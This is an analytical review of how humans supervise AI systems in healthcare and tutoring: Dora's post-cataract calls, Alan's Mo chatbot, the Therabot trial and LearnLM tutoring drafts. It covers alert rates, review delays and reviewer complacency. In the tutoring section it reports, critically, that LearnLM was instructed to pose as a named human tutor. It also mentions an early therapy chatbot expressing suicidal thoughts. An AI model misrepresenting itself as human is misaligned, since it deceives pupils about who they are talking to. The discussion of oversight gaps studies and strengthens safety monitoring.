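The system flagged 60 of the 64 patients who needed care, a sensitivity of 94%. It did not flag 113 of the 131 patients who did not need care, a specificity of 86%. Because only 64 patients needed care, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%.

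"Needing care" is a broad category in these figures. It covers every patient the ophthalmologists wanted reviewed, which was a third of the total. When clinicians phoned those patients back, only 23 had to come in for an examination. Dora had flagged all 23, and none of the four patients it missed needed anything. If only those 23 count as needing care, sensitivity rises to 100% but specificity falls to 68%, because Dora also flagged 55 of the other 172 patients. The published 86% therefore mostly measures how closely Dora's rules match a specialist's judgment of the same conversation.

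Dora and the ophthalmologist both missed problems that can't be detected over the phone. Of the 113 patients whom both would have discharged, 11 later had an unexpected change in their care, usually because a scheduled examination found something that caused few or no symptoms. No patient had a retinal detachment or endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye, so the study didn't test whether Dora would catch the most serious complications. Dora also recognized only 8 of 12 vision problems, perhaps because patients struggled to describe subtle changes with a yes or no. Both supervising ophthalmologists later went to work for Ufonia.

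### What 1,000 calls produce

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell a clinic how many alerts will be real, because that also depends on how many patients need care. Suppose that 50 in 1,000 do. With a sensitivity of 94%, Dora flags 47 of them and misses 3. With a specificity of 86%, it also flags 14% of the other 950, which is 133 false alarms. About one alert in four is real. The published results, scaled to 1,000 completed calls, look rather different:

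| | Real alerts | False alarms | Missed patients | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example with 50 patients needing care | 47 | 133 | 3 | 26% |
| Meinert and colleagues, by the ophthalmologist's judgement | 308 | 92 | 21 | 77% |
| Meinert and colleagues, by need for an examination | 118 | 282 | 0 | 29% |
| Higham and colleagues, routine use | 62 | 306 | 3 | 17% |

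Of the 1,213 completed calls in the last row, 446 produced alerts, and 75 of those alerts were real. Among the 767 patients with "no concerns", four needed a change of treatment within two weeks. The specificity works out to 67%, almost the same as the 68% in the earlier study under the stricter definition. The drop from 86% therefore probably comes more from the change in what counts as a real alert than from any decline in the software, although Higham and colleagues studied a later version and a broader mix of patients.

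The count of four missed patients is a minimum, because nobody examined most of the 767 and some may have gone to another hospital. Over three months, unplanned visits led to treatment changes for 12 patients. The most common reason was swelling at the centre of the retina. This tends to appear after the three-week call, so Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks.

They also report that 63% of patients had no concerns, but that figure leaves out everyone who didn't finish the call. Of 1,580 eligible patients, 222 never answered and 145 answered but didn't finish. Dora cleared 49% of all eligible patients, which is the more useful figure for planning staff time.

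In their cost estimate, Meinert and colleagues assume that a callback takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, worth about £10. The 306 false alarms would therefore take 51 hours and cost about £3,200. In Buckinghamshire, a nurse or doctor used to phone every patient, which at ten minutes each would take 167 hours per 1,000 patients. Calling back only the 368 flagged patients would take 61 hours. In Oxford, about two thirds of patients previously had no planned hospital follow-up, so many of the callbacks there are extra work.

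### Moving the threshold

Ufonia deliberately set Dora's thresholds to err on the side of caution. Invented figures for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom need care, show what a clinic gains and loses by changing them:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts | False alarms | Missed patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 80% | 95% | 40 | 48 | 10 |
| Middle | 94% | 86% | 47 | 133 | 3 |
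| Cautious | 98% | 70% | 49 | 285 | 1 |

Going from the strict setting to the middle one finds seven more patients but adds 85 false alarms, about 12 for each patient. Going from middle to cautious finds only two more and adds 152 false alarms, or 76 for each. At ten minutes per callback, finding each of those last two patients takes nearly 13 hours of a nurse's time. That is reasonable for catching an infection that could blind someone, but not for catching mild inflammation that would have cleared up anyway. Many more false alarms could be acceptable from a chatbot that screens for suicide risk.

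A clinic can apparently sometimes cut false alarms without missing more problems. In *Optimization of cataract surgery follow-up*, Moustafa, Borkar and colleagues (2019) had a technician in Boston ask seven yes-or-no questions in person a week after 170 routine operations. Patients gave at least one worrying answer in 50 cases, including all eight that needed an unexpected change in care. Dropping the questions about floaters and flashing lights would have reduced the false alarms from 42 to 25 without missing any of the eight.

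But with so few cases, a set of questions that catches only 69% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all eight. Retinal problems are also rare after cataract surgery, so a study this small provides little evidence about the two questions meant to detect them. A clinic that dropped those questions would save time every week but might not discover the harm for years.

Wanten and colleagues' results from the Netherlands suggest a better way to reduce false alarms. One week after surgery, a Dutch version of Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients. Clinicians who phoned the same patients found a concern in only one, whom Dora had also flagged. Yet a clinician who listened to recordings of Dora's calls wanted a review after 44 of 100. The recordings evidently left the listener unsure about many patients whom a clinician could clear by talking to them. If Dora asked better follow-up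 questions, such as whether a patient's floaters were there before the operation, it might clear more patients without becoming less cautious.

Repeating a question also carries a risk. Two patients told Dora that they had new floaters, but it failed to register their answers and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had none.

At four weeks, the Dutch version of Dora missed four patients who needed a change in their care. No threshold would have caught three of them, because they had no symptoms and doctors found their inflammation only by examining the eye under a microscope. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a routine phone call but not the final examination.

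### How staff respond to false alarms

Alert fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly or less carefully because so many of them are false. The best-known example in medicine is prescribing software, where doctors override most drug warnings. They are often right to, since many of the warnings don't matter for the particular patient, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss one that does.

The Dora studies don't measure whether this happens with callbacks. A nurse can't dismiss a phone call with a click, and the patient can explain what is wrong, so nurses may be less likely to ignore callbacks than warnings on a screen. Fatigue would more likely show up as late calls or hurried questions. Hospitals could check for it by tracking how soon callbacks happen, how long they last and how often they find a problem.

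The share of alerts that are real should also matter. If one in six is real, a nurse who makes ten callbacks a day will find no real problem on about one day in six. In the first week of the Dutch study, only one alert in 51 was real, and a nurse could easily go a week without finding one. I-PASS grades patients by severity, and a similar grade on Dora's alerts would at least separate a painful red eye from an unanswered question about gardening.

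In one case, a human cancelled a correct alert. A patient told Dora that the eye was white and painless and that vision was good, but asked about sensitivity to light, and Dora flagged the call. Ufonia's trained staff check at least a tenth of calls before the results go to the hospital, and one of them changed the outcome to "no concerns". The patient later came to hospital with new symptoms, and doctors found a piece of the old lens still in the eye. Higham and colleagues don't attribute the mistake to fatigue. Ufonia is adding automated safety checks to the process. It would also make sense to let a checker raise an alert alone but require a second person to agree before one is cancelled.

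Only about one in 190 of the "no concerns" reports belonged to a patient who needed a change of treatment within two weeks, which is rare enough to encourage automation complacency in the clinicians who read them. Reading more carefully might not help much, though, because all four of those patients had told Dora that their vision was good.

### When patients interrupt

*When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Ufonia and Newcastle University, reviewed 35 real follow-up calls and found that in 20 of them patients talked over an important part of what the automated caller said. In one call, the caller asked about pain "or is it feeling pretty comfortable", and the patient said "no" before the question ended. The patient probably meant no pain, but "no" as an answer to the whole question could mean the opposite.

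The researchers ran 1,360 simulated conversations with four small, fast language models to see what gets lost when a patient interrupts. They cut the model off mid-sentence, gave it the simulated patient's interruption, and checked whether it later returned to what it had been saying. In half of the situations, the model was interrupted while asking the question about redness. In the others, it was interrupted while giving an answer about sensitivity to bright light, which had to cover three points: some sensitivity is normal, a red and painful eye needs assessment, and sunglasses help. Each figure below is the share of 30 conversations in which the model never fully asked the question or left out at least one of the three points.

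| What the patient did | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said "no" during the redness question | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Changed the subject during the redness question | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Said "okay, thanks" during the answer about light | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
| Changed the subject during the answer about light | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

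Without interruptions, the models rarely lost anything. The last row counts losing the tip about sunglasses the same as losing the warning about a painful eye, so it may look worse than it is. Changes of subject were also uncommon in the real calls, at 3 of 27 interruptions. Most interruptions came during the symptom questions, so an early "no" is the more pressing problem.

Telling the models to resume after an interruption barely helped. When the patient changed the subject during the answer about light, three models still failed in all ten conversations and the fourth failed in nine. An apology from the patient, which a hospital can't count on, had more effect on some models. When the patient began with "sorry to interrupt", Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67% to 0%, but GPT's rose from 60% to 77%.

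Ellis and colleagues propose a separate checklist of everything a call must cover, but they haven't tested it. An interrupted item would stay open, and the caller would return to it before hanging up. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the version of Dora that the NHS uses in English already works through its symptom questions under fixed rules. In a planned trial in ten languages, a language model will run the conversation, while fixed rules will still decide who needs a clinician. The new version could therefore skip questions that the old one would have asked.

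Those rules treat a missing answer as a potential concern, so a skipped question should at least lead to a callback. They don't help if the model takes an early "no" as a complete answer, or if the patient never hears the warning about a painful eye. The report to the clinician could list any advice that Dora didn't finish giving. Hospitals could also send every patient the warning signs in large print, so that those who interrupt Dora still get them.

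## Chatbots whose messages clinicians check after sending

Mo, a medical chatbot run by the French health insurer Alan, and Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, answer whatever the user brings up, whereas Dora asks patients about a short list of symptoms. Users read each answer before any clinician does. In studies of both chatbots, clinicians checked every message afterwards and rarely had to withdraw or correct one. But a conversation with Mo could easily end before the doctor's review was due, and Therabot needed staff ready to phone a suicidal user at any hour.

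### How Alan's doctors check Mo

Members of the company Alan can ask a doctor questions by chat from 7 am to midnight. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alan added a chatbot called Mo to this service. Mo combines several language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Alan's team first tested models on more than 800 questions from a French medical exam. A doctor then judged Mo's replies to real past conversations, and a second AI simulated patients, including some with emergencies. Alan's employees were the first real users.

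When a patient writes in, Mo restates her problem and asks whether she wants to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If she chooses Mo, a general practitioner (GP) supervises the conversation under these rules:

- The GP must rate each message within 15 minutes by clicking one of four icons.
- The lowest rating hides the message. The patient sees that a message is hidden, and the GP has to take over.
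- The GP can stop Mo at any moment, even while it is composing a message, and Mo never rejoins that conversation.
- If the case is urgent, the GP can contact the patient directly.
- When the exchange with Mo ends, the GP must review all of it and write to the patient, confirming Mo's advice or adding to it.

In the Boston study of AMIE, some clinicians never saw the chatbot's material before the visit. The last rule addresses this problem by requiring the GP to write to the patient, so the GP has to open the conversation. It also gives the patient a chance to ask a human about anything still bothering her.

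### What patients and doctors thought of Mo

The experiment ran for three weeks from 30 September 2024, between 9 am and 11 pm. Patients started 1,566 conversations in those hours. Mo's screening ruled out 640 because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo in a random 474 of the remaining 926 and sent the other 452 straight to a doctor. Of the patients offered Mo, 53 didn't respond in time, 81 declined and 340 accepted. Of those who accepted, 298 finished the conversation.

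| Average patient rating | Offered Mo | Doctor only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.42 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Trust, out of 4 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Empathy, out of 4 | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The differences in satisfaction and clarity are statistically significant but small. Only 17% of the patients offered Mo gave ratings, compared with 24% of the others. Patients who used Mo also heard from a doctor at the end, so the ratings compare Mo plus a doctor with a doctor alone. They can't show how patients would feel about using only Mo.

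The supervising GPs rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall, but they found a potentially dangerous inaccuracy in one. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 "poor" and hid three, none of which did harm. These are good results, but with one such inaccuracy in 298 conversations, the true rate could be nearly 2%.

The GPs also knew they were grading their own service's new tool, and nobody graded the doctors in the control group the same way. Five of the paper's six authors work for Alan and receive stock options.

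Grades for the doctors would have been useful, because their conversations weren't all good either. Lizée and colleagues reviewed the few that patients rated badly. In one, a doctor made a diagnosis too quickly and never answered the question. In another, a doctor offered no referral or options to a patient in psychological distress. That patient was in the control group, so Mo's screening had apparently passed the conversation as suitable, and Mo could just as easily have answered it.

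Alan had about 700,000 members at the time of the study and says it now has more than 1.1 million. Its later post *Researching AI products* describes new features, such as a follow-up message a few days after a conversation. No second set of safety results seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether doctors still check every message within 15 minutes.

### Fifteen minutes is longer than most conversations

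Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, so a typical conversation would last five or six minutes. A GP who took the full 15 minutes to review the first message would read it after the conversation had ended, and hiding a message then would remove it from the patient's screen only after she had read it. Lizée and colleagues don't report how long the reviews actually took.

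The harm depends on how soon she acts. Suppose that users act on a piece of advice after *m* minutes on average, and that the chance of acting in any given minute stays the same. The share who have acted by the time a correction arrives, *t* minutes later, is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). With invented values of *m* for three kinds of bad advice, that gives:

| Bad advice | Average time until the user acts | Acted before a correction at 5 minutes | At 15 minutes | At 12 hours |
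| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take two tablets now | 10 minutes | 39% | 78% | Nearly all |
| Skip tonight's tablet | 6 hours | 1% | 4% | 86% |
| Eat more salt | 2 days | 0.2% | 0.5% | 22% |

A review within 15 minutes is quick enough for the second and third kinds, but one within 12 hours is too slow for the second. For the first kind, even a five-minute review comes too late for two in five users. A doctor watching live, as AMIE's supervisors did, could step in within seconds. It would be cheaper, though, to let the chatbot answer most questions at once and hold back any reply that tells the patient to take, stop or change a medicine now.

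If a GP can approve a draft about as fast as he can write a reply, holding the riskiest replies for review would delay them by only about five minutes, and the other replies would not be delayed. Alan's patients in the control group waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply from a doctor.

### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 US adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through online advertisements. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

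According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% reduction in depression symptoms, includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. A waiting list is also a weaker comparison than the digital workbook that Limbic's app failed to outperform.

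Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), a review, calls this the most rigorous human oversight it found. Most of the other studies it covered reported no human monitoring. Therabot's monitors stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. They contacted participants another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

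Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, and one sent 1,557. If Therabot replied once to each message, the staff had about 27,000 replies to read and corrected about one in 2,100. Alan's doctors hid about one in 420. Each team decided for itself which replies were bad enough to act on, so Therabot's lower rate doesn't show that it was safer.

Therabot's staff may have corrected only serious faults. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, recalls that more than 90% of an earlier version's replies followed best practice. Even a 5% failure rate would have meant about 1,350 flawed replies in this trial. Either Therabot had improved enormously by then, or the staff let minor faults stand, which would be a reasonable use of their time. Such systems can certainly produce serious faults. The Star's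 *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) recounts that the team's first attempt at a therapy chatbot expressed suicidal thoughts of its own.

### An alert at two in the morning

People used Therabot more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Take an invented user in Arizona, a woman with depression who writes at 2 am that she feels overwhelmed and sometimes doesn't want to be here. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes what should happen next:

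1. A classifier built to detect rising risk flags her message. It also flags some people who mention death but have no intention of harming themselves.
2. A button starts flashing on her screen. It can connect her to 911, to 988 (the national suicide and crisis line) or to the Crisis Text Line. She is free to ignore it.
3. Therabot acknowledges what she has written and keeps talking to her. The model generates these replies rather than drawing on a fixed script.
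4. At the same time, a member of the care team phones or texts her, assesses the danger and connects her with more intensive care if she needs it.

The phone call is probably the most important step. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out that showing people a crisis line has become standard practice, though there is little data showing that it works. In the one study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow through. The article argues for "warm handoffs", which generally means the first helper stays with the person until the next one takes over.

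Before phoning her, the staff member on duty should have:

- her exact words, when she wrote them and the messages around them, to help tell a passing thought from a plan
- Therabot's replies since then, and whether she is still typing
- whether she has pressed the button, because she may already be talking to a crisis line
- her phone number, where she is now, and someone nearby who could go to her
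- any earlier alerts, and the name of her therapist or doctor if she has one

The chat may not show whether a user means to act, or how or when, so the team member who calls her has to ask. If she doesn't answer, someone has to decide whether to send help to her home. Participants lived all over the United States, and a 911 call from New Hampshire would not reach a dispatcher in Arizona, so the team should find the right local emergency number when a user joins.

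Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were having no other treatment, so there was often no therapist to tell in the morning.

Therabot keeps the conversation open even if a user refuses to answer the phone. Jacobson argues that cutting off someone who is at least willing to talk to a chatbot could end very badly. Alan, by contrast, switches Mo off in a psychological emergency. That is safer as long as a doctor is on duty to take over, but an Alan member who writes at 2 am must wait until 7 am for one.

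Jacobson's reasoning seems right for a service that runs all night, but the model then writes unscripted replies when a bad one could do the most damage, and the staff read them afterwards. They could reduce that risk by supervising the chat live while an alert is open. Until the woman is talking to a human, whoever accepts the alert would read the messages as they are sent and be able to stop the chatbot.

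Neither Hepburn nor Dartmouth says how long staff took to call or who was on duty at night. The trial's lead author, the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, says in Dartmouth's announcement that the team had to be able to step in "possibly right away". For a clinic, that means acknowledging an alert within minutes and having a second person on call who gets it if the first doesn't respond. A clinic that can't arrange this should tell users plainly that nobody will see their messages before morning, because someone who believes help is on its way may not press the button.

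### Who would do the reading

Reading 27,000 replies at ten seconds each takes 75 hours, or a little over 40 minutes per participant. The average participant used Therabot for about six hours, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions, so reading the replies takes far less labour than providing therapy would.

Even brief checks add up across a large population. In an interview summarized by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre behind Therabot, Jacobson says that even the best-resourced parts of the US have about 35 mental health providers for every 100,000 people, about 33,000 of whom have a mental disorder in any given year. If all 33,000 used Therabot as much as the trial's participants did over eight weeks, they would generate more than a million replies a week. Reading those at ten seconds each would take about 80 full-time staff, more than twice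 the number of providers. Real users would surely write less without daily prompts. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of people who downloaded a mental health app were still using it 15 days later. But even a quarter of the trial's volume would require 20 full-time staff just to read the replies.

With night cover, a service needs someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week. That takes four or five full-time staff, whether the service has a hundred users or several thousand. A trial with 106 users would need one employee for every 20 to 25 of them, and those employees would mostly be waiting for an alert. At the trial's rate, a service with 10,000 users would have about 25 safety interventions a day and could keep its night staff busy. Small clinics would do better to share a rota.

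Alan had an easier task because its doctors were already on duty to answer patients. Alan says its medical chat team has 18 doctors, and they had only about four of Mo's messages an hour to review. If Alan had offered Mo to every eligible patient and use had since grown in line with membership, they would have about 13 an hour, which one person could still manage. It is less clear whether Mo saves the doctors any work, since they have to rate every message, review the whole conversation and then write to the patient themselves. Lizée and colleagues didn't measure how long this took, and they list doctors' workload among the questions for later research.

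Software can save labour by reading every message and passing only suspicious ones to staff. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes one such tool for mental health chatbots. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), a pilot study, 8% of participants set off at least one automated alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to need a phone call. The workload was light, but the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who would produce the most real alerts.

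Software that monitors only the user's messages would also miss many faulty replies. Someone who asks a harmless question about sleeping tablets can get a dangerous answer without ever sounding distressed, so the chatbot's replies need their own check. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) describes a pilot of group therapy with a chatbot in which therapists could look at the conversations and would get an alert if the chatbot generated something harmful. They got no alerts, but that is reassuring only if the detector works, and someone has to read conversations it didn't flag to find out whether it does.

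Reading a random sample of messages is good for finding common faults, but it will miss many rare ones. If Therabot's staff had read a random 5% of the replies, they would have had about an even chance of seeing none of the 13 that needed correcting. The software would have to catch nearly all of the rare, serious faults, and a clinic should see evidence that the software can do this before its staff stop reading every message.

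Therabot's developers haven't faced this choice yet. In August 2026 the chatbot was still available only in approved studies, according to Valley News (2026), and Heinz couldn't say whether it would ever reach the market. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, and Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) credits Jacobson with work on licensing the technology. Some participants grew attached to the chatbot and were disappointed when the trial ended, so the researchers build a formal handoff into the end of each study. Customers of a commercial service would leave at different times, some while they are struggling, and the company would need a handoff for each of them too.

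## Tutors approving each message an AI drafts for a pupil

An online tutor is already at a screen when a pupil needs help, so approving an AI's draft takes seconds, whereas a patient can wait overnight for a reviewed answer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a UK company with an online maths platform for schools, reports a trial in which tutors checked every message the AI drafted. Tutors sent three quarters of the drafts unchanged, and pupils did about as well as with a tutor working alone. But the researchers looked for errors only in the drafts that tutors had changed, so nobody knows how many errors the tutors missed.

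### From a wrong answer to a chat

Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. For example, the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2 is 16, and a pupil who picks 0 has probably worked out 8 − 8 instead of 8 + 8. Her choice is therefore good evidence of what went wrong before anyone talks to her.

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a pre-written hint after a wrong answer. The other 74 went into a text chat whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a tutor checking its drafts. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both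 jobs, and pupils saw the same screen either way.

LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception, her year group and her predicted score. It was instructed to ask short Socratic questions, which lead a pupil to find her own mistake, and never to give away the answer. For example, it might ask her what −4 times −2 is. The tutor could approve the draft, edit it or write a new message, and had to be satisfied sending the final version as their own.

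The instructions also told LearnLM to pose as a named human tutor and included sample replies to rude pupils, one of which ends "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" That is half true when a tutor approves each line, and the pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but it would be a lie without a tutor. Another sample reply includes a promise to note the pupil's name and contact her teacher if the behaviour continues. The paper doesn't describe how the platform would carry out this handoff, so a tutor who approves such a message should be ready to contact the teacher.

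### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors approved 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. Some edits only deleted an emoji, and the median edit altered 59 characters. The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent main purpose:

| Purpose | Share of edits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | 44.3% | LearnLM asks a pupil who has the right answer to explain it, and the tutor gives the explanation instead |
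| Clarity about facts or context | 33.6% | "What does subtracting 0 from 20 tell you?" becomes a question about how many students are in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay" becomes "Great" |

All five tutors who gave interviews complained about the pace. LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, and some pupils got frustrated and lost interest.

The paper's main text discusses pace and tone but leaves the edits for clarity, about 311 of them, to an appendix. The researchers counted only five factual errors among all the edited drafts. Most of the clarity edits presumably reworded a vague question. A confusing question can hold up a pupil as much as a wrong number, so the low error count makes the drafts look slightly better than they were.

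### Errors in the drafts that tutors approved

In three of the five errors, LearnLM got the exercise or the pupil's answer wrong. For example, it treated a pupil's answer to a probability question as "Certain" when it was "Impossible". The other two errors were the Chinese word for triangle in one draft and a wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

The tutors had corrected all five errors, but the researchers' method guaranteed that result, because only the edited drafts went through the coding process in which tutors flagged errors. The researchers describe auditing all 3,617 drafts, but they seem only to have counted the approved ones. The published error rate of 0.1% divides the errors found in the 926 edited drafts by the total of 3,617.

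The true number depends on how many errors the tutors caught:

| Share of errors caught | Errors in all drafts | Errors that reached pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | About 6 | About 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 |

All three rows fit the published results. Even in the last, fewer than 2% of the approved drafts would contain errors, so LearnLM was probably accurate on this material. But the trial can't show whether the tutors were good at checking its drafts. One person could read all the approved drafts in seven and a half hours, at ten seconds each. Ideally they would be mixed with edited ones, without the reader knowing which were which, because a reader who knows that a tutor has approved a message may also become complacent. Planting errors in the drafts would test the tutors' checking more directly.

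### Eleven seconds per draft

After the trial, six tutors took part in a simulation in which six others played pupils and started a new chat every minute. Tutors could handle an average of 2.3 chats at once when working alone and 3.5 when LearnLM wrote the drafts. But the supervised chats lasted longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose only from 35 to 41. The cost per chat, nearly all of it the tutor's pay, fell from about £1.00 to £0.86.

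A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, so a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would review roughly 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. In that time the tutor has to remember who the pupil is, read her reply and judge the draft, while several other pupils wait. People usually become complacent in these conditions. The tutors liked the arrangement, though, and 82% chose supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature.

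Pupils in the tutoring group averaged just under two chats a week. Over 38 school weeks, that would cost about £61 per pupil with LearnLM and £71 with tutors alone. These figures assume tutors are always busy, so the real costs would be higher. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, reports that England's education ministry hopes AI tutoring can help up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. Checking every message for that many pupils would cost at least £27 million a year. That doesn't seem impossible for a government, but saving £10 per pupil is a weak reason to buy the AI, and a company can save far more by checking fewer messages.

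### Whether pupils learned more

| Share of pupils who | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Got the same question right on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The third measure is the most useful because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM with a tutor had an advantage of 5.5 percentage points over a tutor alone, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, which includes zero. The researchers' statistical model gives a 93.6% probability that LearnLM with a tutor was better. The paper calls this "a clear advantage", which is too strong. Eedi's *Launched*, the announcement of a second trial, more sensibly describes the first findings as "signposts, not conclusions".

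The result on the next topic is also weakened by counting only pupils who went on to that topic the same day. They did so after 75% of chats with a tutor alone and 70% of chats with LearnLM. This difference may be chance, but if LearnLM's chats took longer, some slower pupils may have run out of lesson time before they reached the next question. In the most extreme case, where all the missing pupils would have answered it wrongly, the unadjusted gap would shrink from about five points to about one.

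The advantage could still be real. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, who led Eedi's side of the research, suggests that it arose because LearnLM made pupils work out where they had gone wrong, whereas experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. Some tutors told the researchers that LearnLM's questions had taught them to have pupils find their own mistakes too. If these tutors then asked more questions when working alone, the trial would understate the benefit of LearnLM's approach.

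If the questions help, though, the tutors may have done harm by cutting them short. About 410 edits changed the pace, often to let a pupil return to the lesson. A tutor sees at once that a pupil is annoyed but doesn't see how she does on the next topic, so the tutor could easily stop too early. But letting her go may have kept her from giving up on maths for the day. The researchers could find out whether these edits help by randomly sending either the original draft or the tutor's version whenever the two differ only in pace.

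### What LearnLM would do without a tutor

The trial can't show that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", although *Research Notes*, from the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford education research group, says it suggests this. Tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted. In a typical chat of eight messages, the tutor changed about two, and LearnLM then wrote its next draft from the corrected conversation. Without the tutor, one misread answer could lead to several messages about a mistake the pupil never made, and a bored pupil might leave.

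No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, an outside analysis of the trial, estimates that a pupil with an unsupervised tutor would meet about 12 errors a year, assuming 50 messages per maths lesson and five lessons a week. At the rate pupils used the chats in the trial, they would meet less than one a year. Both estimates count only the five errors the tutors caught, so both could be too low.

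Other studies compare AI and human tutors more directly, with conflicting results. *StudentBench* (2026), a study with 2,383 participants, found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors in one-hour sessions on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Neither result shows how an unsupervised LearnLM would do with a class of 14-year-olds.

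According to the newsletter about Groot's work, Eedi wants to let the AI run chats itself and alert a human moderator when a chat goes off track. The most common problem in the trial was that the AI asked one question too many, which software would have to detect from a pupil's short replies. Before relying on such alerts, Eedi could have the software flag chats without alerting anyone while tutors still check every message, then count how many of the tutors' edits came in flagged chats.

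### The returning pupil

LearnLM received no information about earlier chats. One tutor said that if she had already helped a pupil twice, it could not write "Oh Sarah, it's you again. Hi!" The greeting is minor, but a tutor who remembers Sarah can also use what happened last time. If a number line helped Sarah with a sign error last Tuesday, the tutor can go straight back to it, while LearnLM asks the same first question again.

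The tutor's memory helps only if Sarah gets the same tutor again, and 17 tutors shared the work. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* cites research suggesting that pupils are more engaged and learn more when they keep the same tutor. A short record of each chat would help both a new tutor and the assistant. It could list Sarah's mistake, the explanation that worked, and whether she got the next question right.

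Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a trial designed to measure the value of such a record. It began in spring 2026, and Eedi's announcement gives the size as 1,525 pupils in ten schools. Each pupil stays for the whole trial in one of four groups:

- standard Eedi material without a tutor
- AI that knows only the current question, the wrong answer and the misconception
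- the same AI with the pupil's history, including past quizzes, earlier misconceptions and how she responded to previous tutoring
- a human tutor working alone

The main outcome is a standardized maths test, which is a much better measure than the next multiple-choice question. A tutor still reviews every AI message, so this trial can't show how the AI performs alone either. The researchers expected only a 59% chance of detecting a small effect of the pupil's history, 0.1 standard deviations on the test. Eedi planned to publish results by September, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

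The history leaves out the pupil's name, age, gender and ethnicity. Groot mentions a Stanford study in which an AI tool for feedback on writing, when given such data, gave Black students more praise and softer feedback than white students. Eedi's caution seems wise, since none of these details help to explain a sign error. But although the history may show the AI that a pupil has made the same mistake twice, it doesn't include her name, so the tutor would have to add a personal greeting.

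### Suggestions for the tutor

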